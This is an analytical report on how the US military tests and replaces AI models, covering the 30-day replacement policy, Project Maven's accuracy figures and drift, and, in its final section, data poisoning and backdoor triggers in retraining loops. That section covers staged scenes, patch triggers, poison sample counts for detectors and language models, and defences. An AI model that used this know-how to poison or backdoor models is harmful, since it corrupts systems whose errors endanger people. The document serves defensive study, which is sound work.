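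### The 30-day policy and the change of vendors

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made rapid model replacement a policy. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors that would allow it to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this ability a primary criterion for buying models. Kane and Chaudhry describe the policy as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days, but Hegseth asked for a process that "enables" this. The White House memorandum, signed in June, calls for access to the most advanced models "without delay" and does not specify a number of days.

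First approvals have taken longer. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work on 31 August after months of security testing. Updates to an approved product may take less time.

The department was also replacing Claude because of a dispute over its use. Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and in February the government ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. A district court ruled in August that the government had acted unlawfully, but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

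In March the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In May the department increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's products by 10 September, and that the Maven Smart System work had moved months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

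Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. These reports of preference and speed do not show which model makes fewer errors.

### What a replacement does to the baseline

When a new model arrives, the old test scores, edit rates and alarm limits apply to a model that is no longer in use. An edit rate of 40 percent might have been normal for the old model but could be a sign of trouble in the new one.

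As with a detector, reviewers need two sets of about 294 checked answers to notice a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, one for the baseline and one for the later comparison. At ten answers a day, each set takes about 29 days. The 30-day policy limits the delay after a release, not the time between releases, but Michael said the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". If the department installed a new model every 30 days, reviewers would finish each baseline just as it became obsolete. With three models and ten types of task, they would need 30 baselines, or 8,820 checked answers.

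Testers can save time by rerunning the fixed questions and stored requests on the new model before anyone uses it. To compare the two models on new requests as well, they need to keep the old one running, which may be impossible after a dispute with its vendor. The White House memorandum does allow waivers of up to a year, for testing and other purposes, when agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly breach its policies.

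Accuracy may fall after a language model is replaced because users' prompts and routines were built around the old model. Installing a new model takes minutes, but users may have spent months developing those prompts and routines. Testers could try rewritten prompts on the new model before concluding that the model itself caused the drop.

### Who can see the failures

Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, according to the undisputed facts in the court's order. The government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Even if it could, a prompt's score would not show whether the answer was correct. The company also said that, apart from the negotiations over its terms, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because users do not report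 errors they fail to notice.

The department or its contractors therefore have to do the monitoring. Anthropic has argued that the Pentagon can test models before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Such tests cannot cover later changes in data or use. Access can also be a problem inside the government. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had no programming interface, which other software would need in order to send requests to the models. Testers with the same access would have to enter their weekly questions by hand.

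Several of the wider gaps that Rao and colleagues catalogued in their March 2026 report, NIST AI 800-4, would affect Maven Smart System.

| Gap or barrier | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No established baselines or thresholds for action | Nobody knows how many bad summaries should trigger a return to the old model |
| No systematic way to compare models | User preference decides which model to use |
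| Measures depend on the task | A good test of summaries says little about plans |
| Vendors add features quickly | Staff use a feature before testers have a way to check it |
| Human review is hard to expand | When users double, the same reviewers check half the share of answers |
| Too few qualified experts | Monitors track what is easy to count |

The last problem could be serious because future funding will largely depend on the measures of usage and mission impact that Hegseth's strategy calls for. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try to improve it. An office that needs high usage to keep its budget has little reason to look for errors that might discourage users.

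### The case for and against speed

Hegseth argues that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Michael added that the military had been wrong to rely on one model, because its vendor might have fallen behind. Faster updates can also remove known faults sooner. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the White House memorandum requires both speed and safeguards.

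The safeguards are arriving later than the models. The memorandum gave officials until early October to submit standard testing methods for review, but most classified work had moved by then. The department's manual for operational testing of AI excludes generative models. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. Kahn worries that people will trust the replacement too much at first, because they will check for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

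Users can therefore miss more errors for a while after switching to a better model. In the comparison above, the old model made 65 errors in 400 answers and the new one made 45. Suppose users catch 60 percent of the old model's errors because they know its usual errors, but at first catch only 30 percent of the new one's. They would miss 26 errors with the old model and about 32 with the new one. The new model is safer once users catch more than about 42 percent of its errors. If it made only 30 errors, users would miss 21 at first, so it would be safer from the first day.

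The case for replacing a model quickly depends on how much better the new model is and how quickly users learn its faults. The department could measure both by first giving the new model to a tenth of users, planting known errors in their training exercises, and leaving everyone else on the old one.

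## Project Maven's retraining cycles and reported accuracy

Maven has used object detectors since December 2017 and added language models only recently. The public record on the detectors consists of a handful of accuracy figures from officials and journalists. Most of the figures from after the first year come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book on the project came out in 2026.

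### Six updates in eight days

The Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. By December, a small team had installed the first algorithms at a site in the Middle East, where analysts used them on video from a small drone called ScanEagle. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trial, and about 80 percent of the time just over a week in. The team refined the software six times in about eight days.

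Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer overseeing Project Maven, wanted the team to refine a model "in the first five days of a real-world deployment". He explained that developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the new site still looked different. It might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that some of the training videos lacked.

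The first flights over a new site provide footage that developers could not have collected beforehand, and analysts label it when they correct boxes the algorithm has drawn wrongly. Until the algorithm is retrained, those analysts work with a less accurate tool. The team could update the algorithms quickly more easily in 2017 because they ran on the computers that received the video, so no software on the drones had to change.

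A gain of 20 points is large, but Government Executive did not report how many objects the team scored. A rise from 60 to 80 percent could easily be luck with 20 objects in each test, but almost certainly not with 200. The later score would also be too high if the team tested the software on footage just used to refine it. Even a real gain may not carry over to other sites, because all six rounds of adjustment were to one stretch of scrub.

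### What the first users found

Allen (2017) wrote that military intelligence users strongly praised the new technology. Manson's book is much less favorable about the same period, but it describes a deployment in Somalia, so the two accounts may concern different sites. Kraus recounts that special operators there abandoned the software, and that when they tried it again, more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* adds that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and that in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

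The 80 percent reported in 2017 could still be true of such a model if it measured recall, which false alarms do not affect.

The software also had some successes. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. These cases show that the software could outperform people, but not how often. The team already knew the shepherd was in the video, and a model that flags enough bushes will eventually flag one with a person in it, even if most of its detections are false.

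Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven until late 2021, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars. According to Manson's book extract *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, he argued that this was the only way to improve AI and to build fighters' trust in it. The 2017 trial supports his argument about improvement, because archived video was a poor substitute for footage of the site itself. But operators in Somalia unplugged the software after seeing it at its worst, which is evidence against his argument about trust. Early fielding also puts some of the risk on people near a target while the developers learn.

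### Collecting and labelling the footage

The Maven team struggled with the first two steps of the retraining cycle, collection and labelling. Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old drone video, but that the video was stored in cupboards and would not work with current systems. The team had to persuade other parts of the military to let it collect a steady supply of new recordings, including video from helicopters.

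Allen reported that by December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. The first labellers were volunteers from the military services. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with varying success. Manson said that labelling still causes problems, and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

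Bad labels distort measured accuracy as well as training. If a random tenth of the yes-or-no labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model will score 90 percent, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time will score about 74 percent.

Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At one minute per image, labelling them would take 167 hours, or more than eight hours for a team of 20. Adapting an existing model usually takes far fewer images than training a new one, which may be how Project Maven's developers managed an update every day or two in 2017.

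### Google's exit and the break in upkeep

Google supplied some of Maven's early algorithms. After protests by its employees in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. The Maven team kept using Google's algorithms while a small startup, Xnor.ai, maintained them. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020 and ended the startup's work for Maven.

Within about a year, the project twice lost the company maintaining these models, both times for reasons unrelated to how well the models worked. A detector that is no longer maintained keeps marking objects as terrain and targets change, but the engineers who knew its training data and usual errors have moved on to other work. Neither Kraus nor The Wire China reports how accurate the algorithms were when maintenance ended, or how long it took to replace them.

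Maven later relied less on any single company. Probasco found that the contractor ECS Federal could quickly add or drop suppliers, and that the programme sometimes gave several suppliers the same computer vision task. This creates competition and lets testers run rival models on the same footage and examine the cases where they disagree.

### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

The clearest public example of performance drift in Maven followed a change of location. *Point, click, destroy*, a review, reports that models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar account, in which both the objects and the background were different and the models fell to "30 percent accuracy or lower". Only the review gives the starting figure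 of 70 percent. Neither account dates the drop, but Manson places it before the war in Ukraine.

A loss of 40 points is larger than most losses in civilian experiments, though consistent with results such as Fang and colleagues' test of car detectors in Utah. "Success rate" could mean either recall or precision, and analysts would notice a fall in precision much sooner than a fall in recall.

### The 90-day cycle

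In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. The corps worked with developers in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to match the Scarlet Dragon exercises. These began with simple simulations and built up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers worked next to the soldiers, taught them to use the system and collected their complaints. The programme also hired a separate company, MORSE Corporation, to set up continuous testing.

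This arrangement set a regular date by which a new version had to work in front of its users. However, a fault that appears at a random point in a 90-day cycle would wait 45 days on average for the next release, long enough for snow to arrive or melt. Soldiers and developers did not always wait that long, and they responded quickly to the weather problem. Operators could act faster still by switching off an algorithm when they noticed its accuracy falling, which Probasco calls "justified skepticism".

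The corps' best-known result is about speed and staffing, not accuracy. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. For a cell of 20, that would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project early on as the corps' commander, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. This let developers change direction, but a cell can become more efficient without its detections becoming more accurate.

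### Overnight retraining for Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed Maven's algorithms to several kinds of shift at once. They could not recognise tanks or find objects in snow, Manson told The Wire China. They could not tell an intact tank from one without its turret, so they were no use for battle damage assessment. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. Part of the trouble may have come from the newer type of image, since Maven had begun training models on satellite photographs only in 2020, but the public figures do not separate these causes.

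The remedy was to retrain the algorithms much faster. Staff gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They then called Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers to demand better algorithms, and developers retrained them overnight, according to Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026). Scores began to recover, though Manson stressed that this took time. By May, about ten weeks after the invasion, the corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, sharing 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The delay was due partly to retraining and partly to other technical problems the corps had to solve.

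Pictures of tanks are easy to collect from a column on a road, but the setting is unusual because the vehicles stand in the open, nose to tail. A model trained on those pictures might have done worse once crews spread out and parked under trees, and developers would then have needed new pictures.

For Manson, the delay mattered because a force may most need fast targeting in the opening days of a war. If retraining starts only when the fighting does, the improved model arrives after those days have passed. The alternative is to collect images of a likely enemy's equipment in peacetime, which works only as long as the enemy does not change how that equipment looks.

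During 2021 and 2022 the project also cut its algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Having fewer algorithms made retraining far more manageable. The table assumes that each algorithm needs 10,000 training images of its own and a baseline of 294 checked cases, the number reviewers need to notice a later fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent.

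| | 1,500 algorithms | 24 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training images | 15 million | 240,000 |
| Checked cases for baselines | 441,000 | 7,056 |

In practice, algorithms can share images, so the first row is an upper limit. The second row is harder to reduce, because a test of a tank detector reveals little about a ship detector.

Choosing the top scorers from many algorithms can also make them look more accurate than they are. If 1,500 algorithms all had a true accuracy of 50 percent, and testers tried each on 100 images, the best two dozen would average about 62 percent by luck. On new images they would fall back to about 50 percent, and a monitor might mistake this for drift. Testers can avoid this by rescoring the chosen algorithms on images not used to choose them.

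### Soldiers, snow and false alarms

In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps were right 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to about 30 percent in snow. Other publications repeat these figures but describe them differently. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives 60 percent as the success rate for identifying objects in tests. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives it as the rate for tanks in good weather, while York's article, like most of the coverage, gives it as a general rate for tanks. The size of the drop in snow depends on which description is correct. If 60 percent is an overall average and, for example, a fifth of the test images showed snow, then accuracy in clear weather was about 68 percent, and snow lowered it by about 38 points instead of 30.

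Project staff found it hard to compare the algorithms with people, partly because they long had no baseline for human accuracy. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more ground than analysts can and then pass its finds to a person. This argument has some merit. If 1,000 tanks were spread evenly over a region and analysts had time to study 5 percent of the images, they would find 42 tanks at 84 percent accuracy. Software that searched every image would find 600 at 60 percent accuracy, or 300 if snow cut its accuracy to 30 percent.

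But the software would also produce false alarms for people to clear. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on the number of real targets. The table assumes that the software finds 60 percent of those targets.

| Real targets per km² | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
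|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 6% |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The same software would be useful over a crowded assembly area but nearly useless over empty farmland. A search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, and an analyst who dismissed one every five seconds would need about 14 hours to clear them. Analysts can reduce this work by searching only where other intelligence suggests an enemy presence, or by raising the confidence threshold and accepting more misses.

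### Collecting ships before a war

In 2023 Project Maven began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train algorithms to detect them, to prepare for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2025 officials showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

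Some of the remaining problems have little to do with training data. Manson told Hendrix that sea spray on the lens of a small drone boat could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship. Retraining cannot restore a blocked view, but a second camera might. The project also had trouble installing its algorithms on other companies' drones, partly because those companies preferred their own software. If the companies use their own, the Navy could end up with several models with different weaknesses, each needing its own tests and updates.

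People working on these systems told Manson that the military would accept more errors at sea than in a city, where a miss is more likely to hit civilians. That argument is weaker in waters with fishing boats and merchant ships. Accepting different error rates would also require a force to set separate accuracy limits for each setting, and no such limits appear in the public accounts of Maven.

### Scale of use in 2026

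Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. By September 2026 the number had grown about fivefold. In October the Marine Corps told organisations at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Palantir's contract for the system is capped at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. US Central Command alone fed the system data from 179 sources in 2024, and CSIS heard from industry that the number has since risen significantly.

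Officials mostly describe Maven's results by number of targets. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is an average of 342 a day. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets US forces could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000.

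None of these accounts of the campaign includes an accuracy figure. CSIS writes that Maven Smart System can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour, and that its performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but it gives no error rates to support either claim. Even a 1 percent error rate would mean that 130 of the 13,000 targets were not what planners believed them to be. Detectors would not have caused all of these errors, because planners also used other intelligence and people approved the strikes.

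An accurate detector would not prevent every mistake. On 28 February a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. It is unclear whether AI played a role, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Even software that recognised the building correctly in every image might not have corrected the maps.

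Combat footage from Iran should be valuable for retraining, but the department is short of computers that can process it. James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres and wants containers of computers near the front. Until it has them, waiting for a secure computer may delay the fielding of better models more than labelling the footage does.

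### Why the figures do not form a trend

Maven's published figures measure different things and different models, so they do not show a single model improving to 80 percent, then falling to 30, then recovering to 60.

| Period | Figure | What it describes | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 60%, then 80% | Objects identified correctly | Government Executive |
| Early use | Over half wrong | Detections | Kraus, from Manson's book |
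| Before 2022 | 70%, then 30% | "Success rates" in two countries | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |
| 2022 | 10–30% | "Detection scores" in Ukraine | Manson in The Wire China |
| 2024 | 60%, about 30% in snow | Objects or tanks identified | Manson's Bloomberg article, in later summaries |
| Later in Ukraine | 10 per km² | False detections | *Point, click, destroy*, from Manson's book |

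The choice of measure alone could produce most of this range. For example, a detector might search an area with 100 tanks and draw 200 boxes, 80 on tanks and 120 on rocks and trees. Of the 80 boxes on tanks, the software labels 50 "tank" and 30 "truck".

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tanks that received a box | 80% |
| Boxed tanks with the right label | 63% |
| Tanks identified as tanks | 50% |
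| Boxes that are on a tank | 40% |
| Boxes with the right place and label | 25% |

An official could truthfully report 80 percent accuracy for this model while a critic reports 25 percent. To compare two of Maven's figures, an outsider would need to know the measure, the choice of test objects and images, and the confidence threshold behind each. The test sets are not public, and the results are largely classified.

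The figures from 2024 and from the book appear in many articles, but nearly all of them trace back to Manson's interviews, so the articles are not independent confirmation. The 2017 figures have been repeated in a similar way. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, for example, credits the 80 percent figure to a press report. The people who supplied the numbers also had reasons to present the work favorably. In 2017 the project had just delivered its first product and wanted to expand, and veterans of the Ukraine effort may remember the early failures as worse than they were because they helped to fix them. Kraus raises the possibility that Manson sometimes received a curated view, but notes that the book often sets out conflicting accounts.

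The reports are better evidence that accuracy fell than of how far it fell. Project insiders had little to gain by inventing the sharp drop in the Philippines, and controlled experiments with civilian images also find large losses in new places and bad weather. A small test set could explain a 40-point fall only if the testers checked no more than a dozen or so objects. The recoveries in 2017 and 2022 are also plausible, since both followed retraining on local images, but nobody has published a comparison of the old and new versions on the same footage.

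The reported figures are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy. The most recent dated figure is from 2024, and suppliers have had two years to replace the models behind it. Today's detectors may be much better over Iran than their predecessors were over Ukraine, and the desert terrain may suit them. They could also be worse over a country where US forces have not yet collected images.

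## Poisoned data in the retraining loop

Project Maven's developers recovered lost accuracy by retraining on fresh footage, overnight in Ukraine's case. But an enemy controls part of what that footage shows. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data used to train or test a model. Biased labels from hurried operators also corrupt the data, but unintentionally. Camouflage and decoys fool a model without changing it, whereas poisoning changes the next version, so the damage can continue after the deception ends.

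### How an enemy reaches the training data

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that an enemy can use camouflage, concealment and deception in front of the sensors to poison both training data and labels, even if cyber defences hold. The enemy can also repeat a staged scene until enough copies reach the training set to poison it.

An attacker needs fewer staged images to poison a retrained model because developers prefer to retrain on unusual images, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of 100,000 field images, or 0.2 percent, show staged scenes. If developers retrain on the 2,000 most unusual images and 160 of these are staged, the staged share of the retraining images is 8 percent. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a similar weakness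 in malware detectors. The defender in the study retrains on the files that differ most from the old training data. The attacker knows only a tenth of that data and cannot change any label, but can upload files to the platforms from which the defender collects new samples.

An attacker could also poison public data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 images, or 0.01 percent, of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, by buying expired web domains that it links to. Labelling contractors, on whom Maven has depended heavily, are a third possible route. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) notes that an enemy could infiltrate contractors who supply training data, but that researchers have studied this less than attacks through the public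 web.

### What the enemy may want

| Aim | Effect on the retrained model | What a test on ordinary images shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | More errors of every kind | A clear fall |
| Hide one class of object | The model misses most missile launchers, for example | A small fall overall, a large one for launchers |
| Plant a hidden trigger | The model fails only when a chosen marking is present | Nothing unusual |

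An overall accuracy average can hide a model's failure on one class, as with covered tanks, but testers who score each class separately would see it at once. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is much harder to find because testers don't know which marking to try. The National Academies consider testing every possible trigger intractable.

An enemy can pursue these aims by staging scenes or by altering files and labels. In a staged scene, the recording is genuine and the annotators are honest. For example, if civilian trucks with a distinctive marking keep driving past the drones, annotators will correctly label them civilian, and the model may learn to associate the marking with civilians. Decoy tanks work differently because annotators mistake them for real ones, and retraining on those labels makes the model more confident that the decoys are tanks. Altering files or labels gives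 an attacker much more control but requires access to a dataset, a contractor or a military network.

### How much bad data an attack needs

The most relevant military experiment comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small coloured patch into some of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They then trained two standard detectors and measured how often a patch in a test picture led to a "military truck" label. The table gives the highest success rate across nine patch sizes and the same model's F1 score on clean pictures, out of 100.

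| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The attack was inefficient and poorly hidden. In many cases, the detectors were as likely to label a clean picture "military truck" as a patched one, so the false labels probably did more damage than the patch. A test on correctly labelled pictures would have exposed the loss of accuracy. However, poisoning a fifth of this small training set took fewer than 300 pictures, and military collections of rare equipment may be just as small.

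Attacks that keep the training labels correct can need far less poisoned data. *Mirage* (2026) describes one against PointPillars, which detects road users in lidar data (distance measurements made with laser pulses). The attack aimed to make the detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars when they carried a trigger object. With 0.5 percent of the training data poisoned, it succeeded 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 42 percent for a random trigger shape. The detector counted any object with a confidence score above 0.1, a low threshold that includes many weak detections.

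*BadDet+* (2026) casts more doubt on attacks against object detectors. It reports that existing attacks still fail in some cases even with a much larger share of poisoned data, and that researchers had tested triggers only in fixed positions on an object. On a real vehicle, a marking's apparent position changes with the drone's viewing angle.

Language models may be easier to poison than vehicle detectors. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that more clean data did not dilute an attack. About 250 poisoned documents made every model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. One hundred documents were not enough. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned finished models, which is closer to what a force would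 do with its own records. The same may not hold for vehicle detectors. Liezenga and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples within one small collection, so their results cannot separate the effect of share from that of number.

### Which attacks are realistic

Many experiments give the attacker more access than an enemy would have. The National Academies judge that attacks requiring free access to a model are unlikely to work against a well-protected Air Force system, although an attacker can sometimes develop such an attack on a similar public model. Liezenga and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an enemy to add invisible noise to images inside a military system. But they assume an attacker who can secretly edit at least a fifth of the training images and labels. That attacker would also need trial and error to find an effective patch. They think an enemy could attach printed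 patches to vehicles but did not test any.

Staged scenes require the least access but have the least experimental evidence behind them. An enemy who stages them cannot see which recordings developers choose or how the new model behaves.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an enemy poisoning a fielded military model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases, none of them military: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, the Russian-linked Pravda network of websites, and research on a model for dosing the drug warfarin. Jennifer Swanson, a senior US Army software official, has nevertheless warned that an adversary might target the military's own training data (Breaking Defense, 2024). *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute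 at West Point, proposes that the United States poison its adversaries' training data. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because both sides would have reason to keep an attack secret and its effects could be mistaken for ordinary drift.

### Records of origin and signed logs

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, recommends recording where data came from and every step in its handling. The person who makes a change should sign it cryptographically, and the log should let people add entries but not alter old ones. If someone changes a label from "tank" to "truck" without authority, the signature no longer matches. The guidance also calls for repeating verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

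Signatures cannot reveal that a scene was staged, because the recording is authentic. The NSA acknowledges that information about a file's origin does not show whether its content is true. A signature also does not help if the authorised annotator is working for the enemy, although it would identify everything that person had labelled.

Reliable dates on training data offer some further protection. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) measures attacks by how early they began and how long they lasted, since an attacker may easily add many samples but cannot backdate them. If analysts learn that a deception began 20 days ago, developers can retrain without the last 20 days of data, though they would also lose whatever those days showed about real changes.

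### Filters and human inspection

Outlier filters remove examples that look different from the rest. Han and colleagues report that filters that start with no known examples often discard large amounts of clean data. Other filters compare new data with a trusted set, but they cite a study in which five such methods failed when less than 1 percent of the trusted set was poisoned. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86 percent of poisoned examples with subtle changes and correct labels.

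Han and colleagues' own filter, SAGE, did much better on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs. SAGE uses a few examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags new images that resemble the poisoned ones. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in attacks designed to make a model misclassify one chosen image, and discarded less than 2 percent of the training data. A force would first have to catch some of the enemy's poisoned images, so the method is better suited to cleaning up after a known attack than to discovering a new one.

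Liezenga and colleagues built a filter to detect visible patches. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on their military images when the patch was 25 pixels wide, but barely detected patches of 10 or 15 pixels. When 30 percent of the data was poisoned, the strongest attack on YOLOv10 used the 10-pixel patch. The researchers do not expect the filter to work well against poisoning without patches, which would include most staged scenes.

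### Limits on each source

Developers can limit how much any one place, unit or contractor contributes to the training data. For example, if no valley may supply more than 5 percent of 10,000 training images, an enemy who stages 2,000 scenes in one valley can get at most 500 of them into the set. To add more, the enemy has to repeat the deception elsewhere, which takes more effort and increases the risk of exposure. But 500 may be enough if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as it did for language models. The limit also makes the model slower to learn a real disguise that first appears in one valley.

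### Protected tests, comparison and rollback

A protected test set contains images whose labels the force has verified, and it never receives data from the field. The National Academies recommend testing models on data kept out of training and isolating that data, because an enemy who manipulates it can hide a failure. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a similar risk for space systems, where an attacker might corrupt the ground-truth products that developers trust. An operator could then send a poisoned model to a satellite as a routine update.

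A protected test set can reveal a general loss of accuracy or a missing class, but not an unknown trigger, and it gradually goes out of date. A force could add a separate set of images of its own vehicles under copies of the enemy's new covers, since the enemy would have no part in choosing those images.

Testers can compare a new version of a model with the previous one on the same images to see where their answers differ, but this can miss slow poisoning. Suppose they accept any version that loses less than 3 points of recall on launchers, and each version loses 2. After five updates, recall has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, even though every version passed. Testers should therefore also compare each version with a fixed older one.

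In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analyse a method that examines the last two changes to a model's parameters together, so that damage from earlier updates does not distort the result. They prove that learning can still converge on the right answer if the attacker poisons only a limited number of updates, however large the changes. The proof covers one family of training methods.

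If a new version fails, developers can roll back to an earlier one. RAND draws a lesson from electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side had to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue another. But rollback restores the old model's weaknesses, and it fails if the older version already contained the backdoor. Waiting for clean data to remove the backdoor is also risky, because further training on clean text weakened one only slowly in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

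### Why filtering conflicts with learning

Retraining is meant to teach a model about new conditions, which look unusual by definition. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) points out that a system that treats all new data as corrupt can never adapt. Poisoned examples that form a consistent pattern can also pass an outlier filter, because they look like a real new condition.

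Suppose developers receive 10,000 field images. Of these, 9,000 look familiar, 800 show tanks under a new kind of netting, and 200 show staged scenes. Assume the attack works if at least 50 staged images remain.

| Filter | Familiar images kept | Netting images kept | Staged images kept | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 800 | 200 | Works |
| Mild | 8,910 | 480 | 100 | Works |
| Strict | 8,550 | 160 | 20 | Fails |

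The strict filter stops the attack but removes 80 percent of the images the model most needed. The new model will probably still miss many tanks under the netting, so the enemy gains something anyway. The mild filter removes 40 percent of the netting images and doesn't stop the attack.

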